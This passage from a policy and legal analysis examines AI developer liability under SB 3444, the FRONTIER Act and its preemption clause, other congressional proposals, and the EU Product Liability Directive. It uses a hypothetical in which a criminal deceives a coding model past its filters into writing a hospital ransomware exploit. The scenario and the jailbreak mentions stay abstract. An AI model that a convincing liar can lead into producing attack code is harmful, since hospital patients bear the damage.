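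The objection to SB 3444 is that it would reduce a company's incentive to take care when the harm is very large. In the hospital case, the patient could sue if a careless developer's model helped a criminal attack one hospital. If the same carelessness let the criminal shut down every hospital that used the program and 100 people died, their families could not sue.

The nuclear industry's liability cap comes with compulsory insurance, a shared fund and inspections, whereas SB 3444 called for published reports, which provide no money to compensate victims.

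### The FRONTIER Act and state law

Congress could override much of this. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have frozen certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Within two weeks, 203 state legislators had asked Congress to remove the freeze. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)). In their letter, they warned that the industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

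In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the duties grow with the company's revenue and spending on AI. All covered developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, normally within 72 hours. The largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier to report on their safety measures at least every six months. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

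Verifiers' reports could help people who sue. Under the text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a verifier must list any failure or material weakness it finds, and the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do. The developer must then publish the report, with redactions for trade secrets and security. If the report warned that criminals could easily get round the filters and the developer had done nothing, a jury would probably consider that strong evidence of carelessness. A developer with a clean report would also show it to the jury, but the verification rules do not give the developer a safe harbour.

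The verifier, however, gets partial immunity. If a catastrophic risk materialises in a model that it assessed, victims could sue it only for death or serious physical injury, and only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might agree to inspect models whose failure could cost billions. But the immunity also covers careless verifiers, which have less reason than developers to fear bad publicity because news coverage will focus on the developer. Licensing would therefore have to deter carelessness.

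The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. The bill would preserve "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers, as well as state rules on deployers, users, the protection of minors and government purchasing.

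The clause does not mention tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked tort suits over them, and a developer could similarly argue that a verdict for the patient is a new requirement. Negligence law is generally applicable, though, so her claim about weak filters would probably survive. A claim that the developer should have published its test results or hired an auditor would be more likely to be blocked. AB 316 and SB 813 would probably also survive, since AB 316 does not concern the three areas and SB 813 does not impose obligations on developers.

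### From a ceiling to a floor

In November, Trahan proposed turning the ban into floor preemption, which lets states set stricter rules than Congress does but not weaker ones. A federal deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents would override California's 15-day deadline, but a state that required a report within 24 hours could keep its rule. A federal ceiling would override the 24-hour rule, because it stops states from requiring more than Congress does.

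Comparison would be harder if a state allowed more time to report incidents but required reports of many more kinds. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether such a law was more protective. Judges would have to answer that question if Congress did not.

The change suits Trahan's critics better than her co-author, Rep. Jay Obernolte, whose office had presented the July bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the change and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

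Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group CCIA, makes the best argument for uniform rules. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he said at a December debate that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most and might lead some services to leave certain states. CCIA has also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

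The cost argument is also weaker for the FRONTIER Act than for state AI laws in general. The bill covers only companies that train very large models, and they can afford to file more than one kind of report. Small businesses that use AI would gain little from the bill's preemption clause, because it leaves state rules on deployers and users in place.

Alan Butler, of the privacy group EPIC, said in the same debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said that three years, the length of the freeze in the June draft, "is a lifetime in AI". He wanted states to keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks. His bill on safety plans and incident reports did not pass the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

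The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in July (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)), but it will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, so the version with a floor has a better chance of passing than the original, though President Trump could veto it. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)).

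The president has already tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. EPIC is right that a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order alone, but a lawsuit can still put pressure on a state. Colorado's 2024 AI law gave developers who met its duties a presumption of reasonable care in suits by the state's attorney general. Colorado replaced that law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

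### Other proposals in Congress

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill but had not published its text. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

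The bill's effect on the patient would depend on who could enforce the duty and how much state law the bill displaced. If injured people could rely on the duty, a breach might prove fault, and she would no longer have to persuade a judge that the developer owed her a duty of care. If only the government could enforce it and the bill also displaced state tort claims, she could be worse off than without the bill.

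Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and let registered outside evaluators review them. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the same three areas as in the FRONTIER Act. Negligence claims would therefore probably survive it too, though a private draft may change a good deal.

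Two older Senate bills deal with liability directly. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or missing warnings. States could still pass stronger protections. Garcia and the father of Adam Raine had testified to a Senate panel earlier that month, and children's safety groups support the bill. Technology trade groups object to treating software like a household appliance. Under the bill, the hospital's patient would not have to argue that a model is a product, but she would still have to show that a defect, and not only the criminal, caused her injury.

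The RISE Act, proposed by the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, would do the opposite for one kind of user. A developer would be immune from civil suits over mistakes that professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, made while using its system at work. In return, it would have to publish documents describing the model's abilities, limits and instructions. Immunity would not cover recklessness or fraud. Lummis argues that a trained professional who knows a tool's limits should answer for using it. That is sensible if the professional could have spotted the error, but otherwise unfair. The bill would not protect the developer in the hospital case, because a ransomware criminal is not a professional serving clients. Neither bill has become law.

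### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union has gone further than any American legislature in making software companies strictly liable. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but an update that substantially changes one can bring it under the new rules.

The directive expressly lists software as a product, and its introductory recitals, which guide judges, include AI systems. Software counts whether the customer downloads it or uses it online, so the coding assistant is covered. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a commercial activity. A company that builds a commercial product on an exempt model can still be liable for a defect that came with the model.

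A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to learn after release, and cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after the sale, unless the defect came from software that the manufacturer still controlled, including a missing security update.

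The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. The directive also deals with the problem that the evidence is usually inside the company:

- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
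- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that she shows they are likely.

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries may remove this defence. A developer whose own documents discuss jailbreaks would find it hard to use.

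Only individuals can claim compensation, so the patient can claim but the hospital cannot. Compensation covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that the claimant does not use professionally. If several companies are liable, the patient can collect the full amount from any of them. Contracts cannot limit her rights, and the directive removes an older option for countries to cap total liability for identical defects.

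### Whether European law covers deliberate misuse

Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability for a defective product does not shrink when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The patient could therefore sue the maker of the hospital's software if the flaw made it less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the criminal's attack would not be a defence. The maker could argue that it was not responsible for the hospital's failure to install the fix, but the flaw was probably in the program when the maker sold it. The hospital's delay would not reduce the patient's compensation either, since the hospital is also a third party.

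Her claim against the developer of the AI model is much less certain. The criminal used the model to attack someone else, rather than exploiting a weakness in it to injure its owner. She would have to show that helping with such an attack makes a model defective. The recitals extend foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and give the examples of an inattentive machine operator and a child. Hacking a hospital hardly fits that category, so a model that did what a convincing liar asked may not be defective.

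The victim has a better argument if the developer advertised safeguards that failed badly, because people are entitled to expect a filter to work reasonably well. She also has a better argument if the developer broke a mandatory safety rule against that kind of harm, because the court would then presume a defect. Once she had established the defect, the criminal's choice would no longer protect the developer. The directive therefore covers deliberate misuse, but makes the developer liable only when the model itself was defective. No court has yet decided when a general-purpose model is defective in such a case.

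The deadline for member countries to turn the directive into national law is also 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published a draft in September 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, the patient could not rely on the directive directly against a private company, but judges would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's proven fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the member countries and the European Parliament. Industry groups had called the directive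 unnecessary alongside the new product rules, and the Commission was under pressure to cut regulation. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

The product directive fills only part of the gap. Because the hospital is an organisation, it would have to sue the AI company under its own country's fault rules and prove, without the proposed presumption, that the company's carelessness had led the model to write the exploit.
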